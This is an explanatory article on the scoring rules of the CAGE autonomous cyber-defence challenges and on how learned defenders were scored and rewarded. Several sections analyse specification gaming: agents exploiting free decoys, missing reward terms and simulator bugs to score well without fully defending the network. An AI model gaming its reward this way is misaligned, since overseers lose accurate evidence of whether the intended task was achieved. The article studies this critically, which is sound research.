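# Scoring rules of the CAGE cyber defense challenges and the behaviors they rewarded

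## The CAGE challenges and how a defender is scored

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges are a series of public competitions in which software agents defend a simulated computer network against a simulated attacker. A "gym" in this field is a software environment in which learning programs practise. A working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) runs the challenges. TTCP brings together some 1,000 defence scientists from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to *The Technical Cooperation Program*, a page by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG). DSTG's *Call for Submissions* (2021), which opened the first challenge, explained that the working group hoped to make the problem accessible to AI researchers from other fields by packaging the security details inside a simulator.

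Entrants submit a defender, and the simulator deducts points for harm to the network and for some repairs. The best possible score is zero, and real defenders score below that. The scores matter because nearly all the evidence that a learned defender could work comes from simulators and small testbeds, since nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working company network. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) call the CAGE series the most used of these simulators. They know of no defender in production whose response policy was trained with reinforcement learning, the method behind most CAGE entries.

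### Four challenges

CAGE 1 ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and required a single agent to defend a small office network. In November 2021 the organisers added an extended version with a deceptive action called Misinform. DSTG's *Call for Submissions* (2022) reports 4 entries, and TTCP lists team Mindrake as the winner.

CAGE 2 ran from April to July 2022 and drew 20 entries. It kept the network layout of CAGE 1 (*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, 2023) but gave the defender many more actions.

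CAGE 3 ran from September 2022 to the end of January 2023. It replaced the office with 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground. Each drone carries dormant malware and its own defending agent. In *Canaries and Whistles*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) describe their entry, Canary, which led the preliminary ranking. It uses hand-written expert rules and no learning.

CAGE 4 opened on 20 February 2024, and its competition phase closed on 10 May. It returned to an enterprise network, now a military base with five cooperating defenders. TTCP's description of the challenge lists other changes: the number of machines varies randomly between episodes, actions take several steps to finish, and the importance of each part of the network shifts with the phases of a mission.

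### The simulator and its agents

All four challenges run on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. A CybORG scenario defines which agents exist, what they can do, how the network starts and how to calculate the reward, as *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains. At each time step, the agents act, the simulator updates the network, and each agent receives an observation limited to what it could plausibly detect. An episode is one complete run, which lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps in CAGE 2, up to 500 in CAGE 3 and 500 in CAGE 4.

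Blue agents defend, red agents attack, and green agents stand in for ordinary users. Entrants supply only the blue agents. The role of green agents has grown over the series. In CAGE 2 they mostly make noise, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes user activity that sets off false alarms for the defender. In CAGE 4 every machine has a green agent that works locally or contacts a server, and blue loses points when that work fails. Green agents there also let attackers in, for example by opening phishing emails.

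Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the organisers' own account of CAGE 2, which is the easiest place to follow an attack. The network has three parts: a subnet of user machines, a subnet of enterprise servers, and an operational subnet whose main server keeps a factory running. Red begins each episode with full control of one user machine, and blue can never evict it from there. To reach the operational server, red repeats the same sequence from machine to machine:

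1. Discover which machines exist on a subnet, and then which services a chosen machine runs.
2. Exploit a weakness in one of those services. This normally gives user-level access, meaning limited control of the machine, with a small chance of full control at once.
3. Escalate to root access, which is full control. In CAGE 2 this step never fails if red gets to take it.
4. On the operational server, use Impact, the action that disrupts the service.

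The gap between exploiting and escalating matters most to the defender, because a mild remedy works before red has root access and fails afterwards.

Red agents in the official evaluations follow scripts. CAGE 2 has three red agents, called B-line, Meander and Sleep. B-line starts with information about part of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the layout and tries to take over every machine on a subnet before it moves on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender will leave a quiet network alone. The CAGE 4 attacker draws each action from a table of fixed probabilities. For instance, once it has root access on a machine whose subnet it has already scanned, it is equally likely to choose Impact or an action that degrades services for users.

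### What a defender can do

The defender has only a few kinds of action. The table lists the main ones with their durations in CAGE 4. In CAGE 2, blue chooses one action at every step.

| Blue action | Effect | Steps in CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Does nothing | 1 |
| Monitor | Reports suspicious activity across the network | Automatic |
| Analyse | Looks for malware on one machine | 2 |
| Decoy | Places a fake service on a machine; attacks on it fail and raise an alert | 2 |
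| Remove | Stops malicious processes; evicts an attacker who has only user-level access | 3 |
| Restore | Resets a machine to a clean state and evicts any attacker, root access included | 5 |
| BlockTraffic, AllowTraffic | Close or reopen traffic between zones (not in CAGE 2) | 1 |

Kiely and colleagues count 145 possible actions for the defender in CAGE 2. Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy can each target any of 13 machines, which makes 143 actions, and Sleep and Monitor are the other two. In CAGE 3, a blue agent can clear low-privilege malware from its own drone, retake another drone over the network, or block and unblock traffic.

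Restore is the strongest remedy and the most disruptive. Users cannot work while their machine is being reset. In CAGE 4 the reset takes five steps, and the agent that ordered it can start no other action during that time. A good human administrator would therefore use Remove when it is enough. Whether a software agent learns to do the same depends on its reward.

### How an agent learns from reward

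Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the network, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, which in CAGE is zero or negative. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions; in most CAGE entries it is a neural network. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make action sequences with a higher total reward more likely. It has to attribute later rewards to earlier actions, since a decoy placed at step 5 may not improve the reward until step 40.

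Hicks and colleagues stress that the designer defines the goal only through the reward function. Nobody has to work out the right defence in advance, but the agent learns nothing about drawbacks that the reward omits. If an action would take an administrator an hour in a real company and the reward has no term for that hour, training gives the agent no reason to use the action sparingly, except that it takes up a step the agent could have used for something else. Similarly, if the reward treats one Restore as equal to ten steps of an attacker sitting on a user machine, the agent will trade one for the other at that rate, whether or not a network operator would.

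Hand-written policies skip the training but not the competition. Their authors see the same scores and can tune their rules to them.

### Reward, score and goal

The reward, the score and the operational goal are easy to confuse. The reward is the number the simulator returns at each step. The score is the summary the organisers use to compare submissions. Both are supposed to represent the operational goal.

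For CAGE 4 the score is the mean total reward over a set of episodes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $i$, with $N = 100$ episodes of $T = 500$ steps. The CAGE 3 score was an average over 1,000 episodes. The CAGE 2 organisers ran each defender for 1,000 episodes on each of the nine combinations of three attackers and three episode lengths.

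Entrants can train their defenders on a different reward from the one used for scoring. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained CAGE 2 defenders on far simpler signals, one of which was a single penalty when the attacker disrupts the operational server. The score also depends on choices outside the reward formula, above all the choice of attacker. In the organisers' CAGE 2 results over 100 steps, which of two leading defenders scored better depended on the attacker. One lost about 14 points per episode to B-line and 17 to Meander, while the other lost about 11 to B-line and 19 to Meander.

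Chance also affects scores. Rice and colleagues ran a leading CAGE 4 defender repeatedly on the same 100 starting conditions, changing only the random draws it uses to pick actions, and its mean score varied by as much as 14.9 points. First and second place on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, so the order of close entries is weak evidence of which defender is better.

The defender's goal is harder to specify because it is not a number. In CAGE 2, the goal was to keep the attacker's presence small while the network kept working. In CAGE 4, the organisers' priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, then enterprise servers where possible, and to maintain access to public services. Bates and colleagues observe that network defence, unlike chess, has no state in which the defender has definitively won. Designers have to decide how heavily to penalise a compromised laptop, a compromised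 server and a lost hour of work relative to one another, and some of those weights will be arbitrary.

Even a well-chosen penalty can fail to count some intrusions. In CAGE 2, red moves before blue in each step, and the simulator calculates the reward at the end of the step. If red takes a machine and blue clears it in the same step, the reward is the same as if the intrusion had never happened, although an operator would still want to know about it.

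### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. An everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get the mark. A CAGE agent games the specification when it scores well under the stated reward without defending the network as the designers intended. This requires no cunning on the agent's part. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy optimises the reward as implemented, regardless of what the designer intended.

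The same text cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, which compares the written reward with a true reward that captures everything the designers care about. The written reward is hackable if a change of policy can raise the total written reward while lowering the total true reward. This definition is precise but hard to apply to CAGE, because nobody has written down the true reward. Anyone who calls a behaviour gaming therefore has to argue about what a network operator would want, and some cases will remain unresolved.

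A strategy that its designers never thought of is still legitimate if it would also protect the real network with trade-offs its operators would accept. Finding such strategies is the main reason to use learning. Kiely and colleagues found that the top three CAGE 2 defenders behaved very differently: one inspected machines and removed intruders early, while two relied heavily on decoys. The organisers had prescribed neither approach.

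A defender can also benefit from a bug in the simulator. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the CAGE 2 penalty for a compromised machine. A defender could therefore ignore the other kinds without losing points, although the designers meant to penalise this. Writers differ on whether this counts as gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats flawed rewards and faulty environments as two overlapping kinds of "reward hacking", its other name for specification gaming, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different repairs. Once a bug is corrected in the code, the original reward may work well. If the code works as its designers intended and the behaviour is still wrong, the reward has to change.

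The CAGE 4 organisers reserved the right to remove from the leaderboard any agent whose makers had gone against the spirit of the challenge by "exploiting any mechanism" for an unfair advantage. They did not try to define in advance what counted as unfair, and told entrants who were unsure to write to them for a case-by-case ruling.

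## The penalties in CAGE 1 and 2

The first two challenges share one set of penalties. Blue loses points for each machine that red fully controls, for each Restore and for each disruption of the operational server. Nothing earns points. Kiely and colleagues give the reward for a single step of CAGE 2 as a formula, which in shorter symbols reads:

$$r = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,m$$

- $h$ is the number of ordinary machines on which red has root access. The formula subtracts one to leave out User 0, the machine that red holds permanently.
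- $s$ is the number of servers on which red has root access.
- $b$ is 1 if blue used Restore in that step, and 0 otherwise.
- $m$ is 1 if red successfully used Impact on the operational server, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose red has root access on User 0, two other user machines and one server, and blue spends the step restoring a second server. The reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

### The value of each machine

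The formula does not specify which machines count as servers. A configuration file in the simulator determines this by giving every machine a value. The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a software repository with a developer guide to CAGE 2, lists these values and the other penalties.

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Red has root access on a user machine other than User 0 (four machines) | 0.1 per step |
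| Red has root access on an operational workstation (three machines) | 0.1 per step |
| Red has root access on an enterprise server (three machines) | 1 per step |
| Red has root access on the operational server | 1 per step |
| Red disrupts the operational server with Impact | 10 per step |
| Blue restores any machine | 1 each time |

If red held all of these machines and disrupted the operational server, blue would lose 14.7 points per step, 10 of them for the disruption.

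Published versions of the penalties agree on the four sizes (0.1, 1, 1 and 10) but differ in the details. The table in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists penalties for a "breach" without naming the level of access. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, penalize user-level access as well as root access, and set the penalty for the operational workstations at 1 rather than 0.1. Sources also differ on how long the penalty for an Impact lasts. Kiely and colleagues define it by whether red carried out the action in that step. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the 10-point penalty continues until blue restores the server, even if red does not repeat the action, and Le and Stadler model it the same way.

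The organisers' test runs provide a check on the penalty sizes. They ran a blue agent that does nothing against B-line, the attacker that takes the shortest route. *Beyond CAGE* reprints the mean losses, which were 480.17 points over 50 steps and 1,134.03 over 100. The extra 50 steps therefore added an average of 13.08 points each to the loss. By that stage B-line holds one user machine, two enterprise servers and the operational server, which it is also disrupting, so the formula gives 0.1 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 13.1 points per step. The figures agree closely, but they cannot settle the disputed details, because B-line never touches the operational workstations and finishes escalating long before step 50.

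CAGE 1 had the same penalties as CAGE 2, though its list of blue actions was different. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022), which describes the winning CAGE 1 entry, lists penalties of 0.1 per step for root access on any ordinary machine, 1 for any server, 10 for disruption of the operational server and 1 for a Restore. The winning defender scored exactly zero against the inactive attacker, even over 100 steps. CAGE 1 must therefore also have excluded the machine that red holds from the start, which would otherwise have taken 10 points off that score.

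### What costs nothing

Restore is the only blue action that carries a penalty. Blue can Sleep, Monitor, Analyse, Remove or place a decoy at every step without losing points for the action. These actions use up only the step itself, and several CAGE 2 entrants ended up with policies that consist largely of placing decoys.

The organisers' formula also gives no penalty for an attacker with only user-level access. Red could have such access on every machine in the network and the reward would still be zero. On a real laptop, that access is enough to read the owner's mail and documents. The omission matters less in the simulator because the scripted attackers go on to escalate their access, at which point the penalty starts.

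The formula also has no term for the simulated users, so blue loses no points when a green agent cannot reach a server. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* explains the 1-point Restore penalty as a penalty for disrupting ordinary users, so this one number represents all the disruption that blue causes. The penalty is the same for a laptop with one user as for a server that a whole office depends on.

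*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) sets out a more detailed objective than the organisers' formula. It separates the defender's losses from intervening, from service downtime and from intrusion, and lets the last two vary by network zone. The organisers' formula counts downtime in full only when red causes it on the operational server. Downtime that blue causes always carries a one-point penalty, however long it would last on a real network.

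### When a Restore repays itself

Because all the penalties are in the same unit, the reward fixes an exchange rate between them. Let $p$ be the penalty per step for red's control of a machine, and $k$ the number of steps of control that a Restore prevents. Ignoring any spread to other machines, the Restore gains points overall only if

$$p\,k > 1$$

Blue breaks even on a Restore after ten steps on a user machine, where $p$ is 0.1, and after one step on a server, where $p$ is 1. If red is disrupting the operational server, blue loses 11 points per step, so a Restore saves many times its own penalty in the first step.

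Under these rates, restoring a user machine in the last nine steps of an episode loses more points than it saves, because the restore carries a one-point penalty and saves only 0.1 points per step. A real network has no last step, so an administrator would have no reason to stop cleaning laptops at a particular moment. Restores make up for their penalty soonest on servers, where they are also likely to interrupt the most people. Putting servers first may be the right priority, since a compromised server is more dangerous than a compromised laptop. But the reward does not account for the greater interruption, because the penalty for a restore is one point in both cases.

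A Restore may also prevent fewer penalties than the ten-step rule suggests. In Le and Stadler's model of CAGE 2, red keeps the service information it gathered on a machine before the reset, so it can exploit the machine again immediately and escalate one step later. If it does, the Restore prevents penalties for only two steps. This avoids a loss of 0.2 points on a user machine or 2 on a server, while the Restore itself carries a penalty of 1. The reset also removes any decoys on the machine, and blue needs more steps to replace them.

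How much blue gains from cleaning a laptop depends mostly on how well blue defends the servers, because red must go through user machines to reach the enterprise servers, and through those to reach the operational server. Against a B-line attack that would otherwise succeed, each step of delay saves 13.1 points, so a Restore on a laptop that sets the attack back by two steps saves about 26. If something else already protects the servers, the delay is worth almost nothing, and cleaning the laptop saves only the 0.1 points per step.

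### A short episode under two policies

An invented episode of eight steps shows how the penalties add up. Red moves first in each step. Its attacks on a laptop called User 1 always succeed, giving it user-level access and then, one step later, root access. Under the clean-up policy, blue restores User 1 one step after red gains root access. Under the containment policy, blue places a decoy on the nearest enterprise server at the start and leaves User 1 alone. In this example, the decoy stops every attack on the server.

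| Step | Clean-up policy | Reward | Containment policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red exploits User 1; blue sleeps | 0 | Red exploits User 1; blue places a decoy on the server | 0 |
| 2 | Red gains root access; blue sleeps | −0.1 | Red gains root access; blue sleeps | −0.1 |
| 3 | Red scans the server; blue restores User 1 | −1 | Red scans the server; blue sleeps | −0.1 |
| 4 | Red exploits User 1 again; blue sleeps | 0 | Red attacks the decoy and fails; blue sleeps | −0.1 |
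| 5 | Red gains root access; blue sleeps | −0.1 | Red tries again and fails; blue sleeps | −0.1 |
| 6 | Red scans the server; blue restores User 1 | −1 | Red tries again and fails; blue sleeps | −0.1 |
| 7 | Red exploits User 1 again; blue sleeps | 0 | Red tries again and fails; blue sleeps | −0.1 |
| 8 | Red gains root access; blue sleeps | −0.1 | Red tries again and fails; blue sleeps | −0.1 |
| Total | | −2.3 | | −0.7 |

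Containment scores much better, and its lead grows with time. If both patterns continued for 30 steps, containment would total −2.9 and the alternative −11. However, red keeps full control of a laptop for the rest of the episode. The penalty is the same whether that laptop sits in a meeting room or holds payroll records, though an operator might accept this only for the meeting room laptop.

The result also depends on the decoy, because containment scores better than clean-up only if the decoy keeps red off the server. If a single attack got past it and gave red root access on the server, and blue restored the server in the next step, containment would lose 2 more points: 1 for the step in which red held the server and 1 for the Restore. Its total would then be −2.7, slightly worse than clean-up.

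### How the organisers computed the score

The CAGE 2 score combines nine sets of 1,000 episodes, one for each pairing of an attacker (B-line, Meander or the inactive Sleep agent) with an episode length. It is the sum of the nine mean rewards:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a}\;\sum_{T \in \{30,\,50,\,100\}} \bar{R}_{a,T}$$

Here $\bar{R}_{a,T}$ is the mean total reward over the episodes of length $T$ against attacker $a$. The CAGE 1 protocol was the same, except that Foley and colleagues describe the final score as the average of the nine means, which gives the same ranking as their sum.

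Using more than one attacker keeps a defender that specializes against one of them from winning. Foley and colleagues trained one CAGE 1 defender only against B-line, and it lost 10.80 points per episode against B-line and 61.05 against Meander. Their winning entry had a controller that chose at each step between a B-line specialist and a Meander specialist.

Adding up the three lengths gives earlier steps more weight. If a defender behaves the same way at every length, its expected losses in the first 30 steps count three times, because all three lengths include those steps, and its expected losses after step 50 count once, because only the longest episodes run that far. Even so, most of the losses occur in the 100-step episodes, which account for more than half of the CAGE 2 winner's score.

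### What the inactive attacker tests

A defender's score against the Sleep attacker shows only whether it avoids needless Restores. Sleep never acts, so red never controls any machine except User 0, and blue can lose points only by using Restore. A defender that did nothing would score a perfect zero, and so would one that placed decoys at every step because it believed it was under heavy attack. Nearly every CAGE 2 submission scored zero against Sleep. Kiely and colleagues conclude from this that the learned defenders had recognised that there was no threat, but the scores don't establish that.

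The organisers' simple baselines, which *Beyond CAGE* reprints, confirm this. The paper omits the results against the Sleep attacker, which does nothing, but subtracting the other six means from each total gives them. A defender that picks actions at random lost 16.2 points to Sleep over the three episode lengths combined, a total of 180 steps. Since 13 of the 145 blue actions are Restores, it should use about 16.1 of them in that time, so Restores explain the whole loss. A second baseline, a fixed rule that uses only Restore, lost 165.5 points over the same 180 steps, so it reset a machine in about nine steps out of ten. False alarms from green users are a likely cause.

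### The results

The table gives mean rewards for both winners and for the organisers' four CAGE 2 baselines. One baseline is a defender trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The CAGE 2 totals include the Sleep attacker. The CAGE 1 total is the sum of the means that Foley and colleagues report.

| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 50 | B-line, 100 | Meander, 30 | Meander, 50 | Meander, 100 | Total |
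|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1 winner (Mindrake) | −2.83 | −3.56 | −8.09 | −2.66 | −3.22 | −4.58 | −24.94 |
| CAGE 2 winner (CardiffUni) | −3.41 | −6.41 | −13.76 | −5.64 | −8.69 | −16.60 | −54.57 |
| PPO baseline | −8.75 | −14.92 | −30.19 | −7.31 | −12.04 | −22.21 | −95.47 |
| Restore baseline | −58.33 | −93.05 | −184.34 | −44.29 | −85.75 | −192.63 | −823.89 |
| Random baseline | −154.06 | −347.10 | −726.92 | −33.43 | −171.49 | −566.41 | −2,015.61 |
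| Baseline that does nothing | −218.65 | −480.17 | −1,134.03 | −39.31 | −267.60 | −972.43 | −3,112.20 |

In 30-step episodes against Meander, doing nothing scored better than restoring machines, and acting at random scored better than both. Meander explores slowly, so in a short episode it does little damage on the valuable machines, and a defender can easily lose more points to Restore penalties than it saves. By 100 steps, Meander has reached the operational server, and doing nothing is by far the worst choice.

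Each challenge had its own release of the simulator, and the larger set of actions in CAGE 2 made a good policy harder to find. So although the CAGE 2 winner's total penalty was more than twice the CAGE 1 winner's, this does not mean that defenders got worse.

A defender can also have a small mean loss and still suffer rare, severe attacks. If red disrupted the operational server for ten steps in one episode out of twenty, this would add only about 5 points to the mean loss. Mean losses below 10 points, the penalty for one disruption, are therefore not enough to support Foley and colleagues' inference that on average red never compromised the server. A total also doesn't show which kind of harm occurred. Ten points could come from one step of Impact, ten Restores, or red controlling a single laptop for 100 steps.

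In CAGE 2, the leading entries finished close together. *Beyond CAGE* gives −54.57 for the winner and −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46 for third, fourth and fifth place. The second-placed defender, entered by the same researchers, scored −57.14 in their own runs, slightly behind the official score of third place. Le and Stadler report that the winner's reward over 100 steps against B-line had a standard deviation of 4.25 points between episodes. Combining their figures for all six active conditions, each run for 1,000 episodes, gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points on the total. The winner's lead is therefore real, at least against these attackers, but the order of the next few places could be due to chance.

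The gaps between scores were wider lower in the ranking. Seventh place scored −69.88, and the fourteenth-place entry scored −120.15 when its authors ran it, worse than the organisers' PPO baseline. The weakest of the 17 defenders in Kiely and colleagues' results lost about 146 points in total, nearly half of them to Meander in the 100-step episodes. Kiely and colleagues left out another entry, which planned its moves by tree search and was too slow to complete the evaluation.

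It is hard to say how much the winner could have been improved. *Beyond CAGE* also reports a defender trained under ideal conditions, with no false or missed alarms and advance knowledge of which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, almost the same as the winner, which might suggest the winner was close to the limit. Le and Stadler later did clearly better with a method that keeps a running estimate of the network's hidden state. Its mean rewards against the two active attackers add up to −45.18. However, they trained a separate policy for each attacker and ran only 100 episodes per condition, so their defender had an easier task than the competition entries. Nearly all of the gain came against Meander, where the loss over 100 steps fell from 16.6 points to 11.56.

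## Free decoys in CAGE 2

Most of the leading CAGE 2 defenders relied heavily on decoys. Of the 145 actions available to blue, 104 place a decoy, and the reward does not penalize placing one. This heavy use may have been sound defence or a way of exploiting the scoring, depending on how the scripted attackers respond to decoys and which real-world drawbacks the reward leaves out.

### How a decoy stops an attack

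A decoy imitates a network service with a known weakness, such as a web or mail server. If red scans a machine and picks the decoy as its target, the exploit fails. As Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, blue's observation also shows the machine as exploited when a decoy is triggered, though blue still can't tell exactly which exploit red tried.

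Each kind of decoy works only on some machines, because the machines differ in operating system and free ports. A decoy placed on the wrong machine does nothing and wastes a step for blue. An agent has to learn by trial and error which decoys suit which machines.

Two formal models of CAGE 2, both drawn from its source code, treat decoys differently. In Le and Stadler's model, a decoy adds a fake service that can divert red from the real ones, which stay vulnerable. Red's list of services changes only when it scans, so a decoy that blue places after the scan has no effect until red scans again. In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, an active decoy blocks any exploit of the matching weakness, even if blue placed the decoy after the scan. In both models, the decoy stays in place until blue restores the machine.

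### Why decoys paid

Placing a decoy takes blue one step, and Kiely and colleagues estimate that it delays red by at least two steps in most cases. A two-step delay saves blue about 26 points against a B-line attack that would otherwise succeed, and placing the decoy carries no scoring penalty.

Placing a decoy uses one of blue's steps, but blue often has little else to do with that step. Foley and colleagues recorded the attackers' opening moves and found that red needs at least three actions before it gains user-level access to a new machine. During those steps blue has nobody to evict, so Remove and Restore would achieve nothing. Placing decoys is the only action that improves blue's position before the attack arrives.

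Decoys also worked much better because the attackers followed simple scripts. Kiely and colleagues describe the red agent as continuously exploiting fake ports on a machine. A human attacker whose exploit failed would probably try something else.

A simplified example gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a machine has $r$ real services that red can exploit and $d$ decoys, and that red picks among them at random. The expected number of failed attempts before red gets in is:

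$$\text{without memory: } \frac{d}{r} \qquad\qquad \text{with memory: } \frac{d}{r+1}$$

An attacker "with memory" never tries the same failed service twice. With one real service and three decoys, it fails 1.5 times on average before getting in, while an attacker without memory fails three times. The attacker with memory needs at most four attempts, but the one without memory is still outside after ten attempts in about 6% of cases.

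The advantage is greater if red prefers one exploit, because a decoy that imitates the service that exploit targets could hold red up for the rest of the episode. Foley and colleagues point out that a defender who knew the attacker's preference could place decoys on the targeted service. A learning agent that trains for millions of steps against the same two scripts can pick up such preferences without being told about them.

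### Decoys in the leading submissions

Kiely and colleagues charted how often each of the top defenders used each type of action. Each loss in the table is the midpoint of its 95% confidence interval, and the total covers both active attackers at all three episode lengths.

| Defender | Main approach | Loss to B-line, 100 steps | Loss to Meander, 100 steps | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Analyse and Remove, with far fewer decoys | 13.8 | 16.6 | 54.6 |
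| Agent 2 | Decoys, mostly of four types | 11.4 | 19.4 | 56.9 |
| Agent 3 | Decoys of six types | 12.8 | 17.7 | 57.1 |

Agents 1 and 3 each have a controller that hands decisions to specialist networks. Agent 2 takes a vote among many networks. Only 2.5 points separate the three totals, so an entrant could do very well with or without heavy use of decoys, and the winner used them least.

Agent 2 did best of the three against B-line and worst against Meander. That would be expected if decoys work best on an attacker that follows a fixed route, but the agents also differed in design and training, so three results can't establish it. Agent 2's behaviour also fits this explanation. Against B-line it placed many copies of one decoy, a fake file-transfer server called Femitter, while against Meander it spread many kinds of decoy across the network and used Restore more often. Kiely and colleagues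 connect this to B-line persisting with its planned attack.

Agent 1 did use some decoys. They made up a larger share of its actions in short episodes than in long ones, and Kiely and colleagues suggest that the best strategy may change late in an episode. Placing decoys early would alone produce this pattern. If an agent places ten decoys at the start and then inspects machines for the rest of the episode, decoys make up a third of its actions in a 30-step episode and a tenth in a 100-step one.

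Agent 1 favoured the Femitter decoy too. This may be partly due to a simulator fault, found by Emerson and colleagues, that prevented blue from removing that decoy from a machine.

The team at Apple that built Agent 2 also entered five other defenders. According to *Beyond CAGE*, five of the six favoured decoys. The exception used Monitor far more than the others and finished fourteenth. By some measures it was also the most careful of the six, since it never tried to remove malware from a clean machine, never sat idle and never acted on a machine that red could not reach. Another of the team's defenders averaged 11 actions per 100-step episode on unreachable machines, yet finished tenth with a much better score. The team concluded that the mix of actions, and probably the placement of decoys, mattered more than avoiding such mistakes.

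That is plausible, though the fourteenth-place entry also had a different design, with one network choosing the action and another choosing the target. The comparison does show that wasted effort matters little under this reward.

### How many attacks decoys blocked

Action counts show how often a defender placed decoys, but not whether the decoys worked. To examine this directly, in 2025 Claypoole and colleagues at SRI, an American research institute, analysed 9,000 episodes played by two open-source CAGE 2 submissions across nine configurations. They tracked the state of each machine through the episode instead of relying on the total reward, so they could see when red broke in, when blue cleared it out and what each action changed. They also used these records to measure how often important actions, including Remove and Restore, had no effect.

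Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red root access directly. Random choice between real and fake services could not produce such a high rate. Even with all eight kinds of decoy on a machine with a single real service, an attacker choosing at random would hit a decoy eight times in nine, or 89% of the time. Red must therefore have favoured the services that the decoys imitated, or the decoys must have protected the real services as well as diverting attacks from them.

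Blocking these exploits is especially valuable to blue because they give root access at once. Remove does not work against root access, so blue has to use Restore, which lowers its score and also deletes the decoys on that machine.

As direct root exploits fell, exploits that gave only user-level access rose. Red still got into machines, but with access that carries no penalty and that blue can still end with Remove. This is an improvement for an operator, since the attacker has less control and the defender has more time. However, penalties fell more than break-ins did.

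The effect also differed between subnets, probably because the machines run different services. Le and Stadler list the services on 11 machines and the access that each one gives:

| Machines | Services that give root access | Services that give user-level access | Services that red cannot exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four user machines | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Three enterprise servers | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Four operational machines | 4 | 0 | 0 |

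On most user machines and two of the enterprise servers, red can also exploit a web or file-transfer service that gives only user-level access. If decoys absorb its attempts to gain root access, some of its later attempts will reach such a service. Each operational machine runs only one real service, a remote login service, and exploiting it gives root access in this model, so red has no weaker option there. The model may exaggerate this difference, because Kiely and colleagues say that exploits have only a small chance of giving root access directly.

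The effect of decoys also depends on how many real services a host runs. If blue places three decoys on the operational server and red chooses at random, red's chance of success on each attempt falls from 100% to 25%. On an enterprise server with four real services, three of them exploitable, the same three decoys reduce it only from 75% to 43%. Decoys are therefore most effective on the operational server, where an intrusion carries the largest penalties.

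### Decoys fitted to one network

A decoy policy that works well on the competition network can fail on a slightly different one. In *Beyond CAGE*, the Apple team swapped the operating systems and services of two enterprise servers and reran its six defenders without retraining them. The network layout and attack route stayed the same. Agent 2's total loss tripled, from 57.14 points to 172.3. Its loss over 100 steps against Meander rose from 19.45 to 45.1.

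According to the team, the losses to Meander occurred because the agents kept placing the decoys they had learned for each server, which no longer suited the operating system. The swap did not make the attack itself more dangerous, since the baseline that does nothing and the one that only restores machines scored within a few percent of their original results.

Decoys can't be the whole reason, because the entry that favoured Monitor also did much worse, with its loss rising from 120.15 points to 255.6. All six defenders receive their observations as a list of bits in which each position belongs to a named machine, so they learn habits for particular machines, including decoy placement. An administrator who knew what each server ran would not have made the same mistake.

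The Apple team found that the random seed, which fixes the simulator's random draws, affects which attack methods red uses and therefore which decoys work. The organisers kept the seed constant during the evaluation, so a defender's official score reflects how well its decoys suited one set of draws. The team's impression, however, was that its own defenders ranked in roughly the same order under other seeds.

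### Whether heavy use of decoys was gaming

The argument for calling it gaming is that the reward omits the drawbacks of decoys. On a real network, someone has to install, update and keep track of every decoy, and each one uses some memory and processing time. A decoy may also conflict with other software on a machine that people depend on, and a badly built one could give an attacker a new way in. An operator could reduce this risk by running decoys on separate machines, but in CAGE 2 they run on the same machines as the real services.

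The *ARCD Newsletter Feb 2025* (2025), from a British research programme on autonomous cyber defence, reports that deploying deception still depends on people to configure it. In CAGE 2, an agent can deploy a decoy at every step with no preparation. The programme was also investigating whether AI could produce fake files and systems that resemble genuine ones closely enough to fool an attacker. A CAGE 2 decoy is always convincing, no matter how often red has attacked it.

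However, deception is an established form of defence, and the organisers included it deliberately. They supplied eight decoy actions and set no limit on their use. They kept the option in the fourth challenge, and *CAGE Challenge 4*, their description of that competition, states that both blue and red may use deception. An agent that places decoys is using actions the organisers gave it for that purpose, and the decoys do keep red away from important servers.

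Foley and colleagues tested whether their CAGE 2 agents were defending the network or exploiting a badly specified reward. They hid parts of the observation from trained agents and measured how much the reward fell. The mean reward of their Meander specialist fell to −781.23 when they hid the information about red's access to machines, and to −44.70, about 2.5 times its normal loss, when they hid which machines red had scanned. A second method, which estimates how much each input contributes to a decision, also ranked red's access as the most important input. They concluded that the agents were aware of the need to remove attackers.

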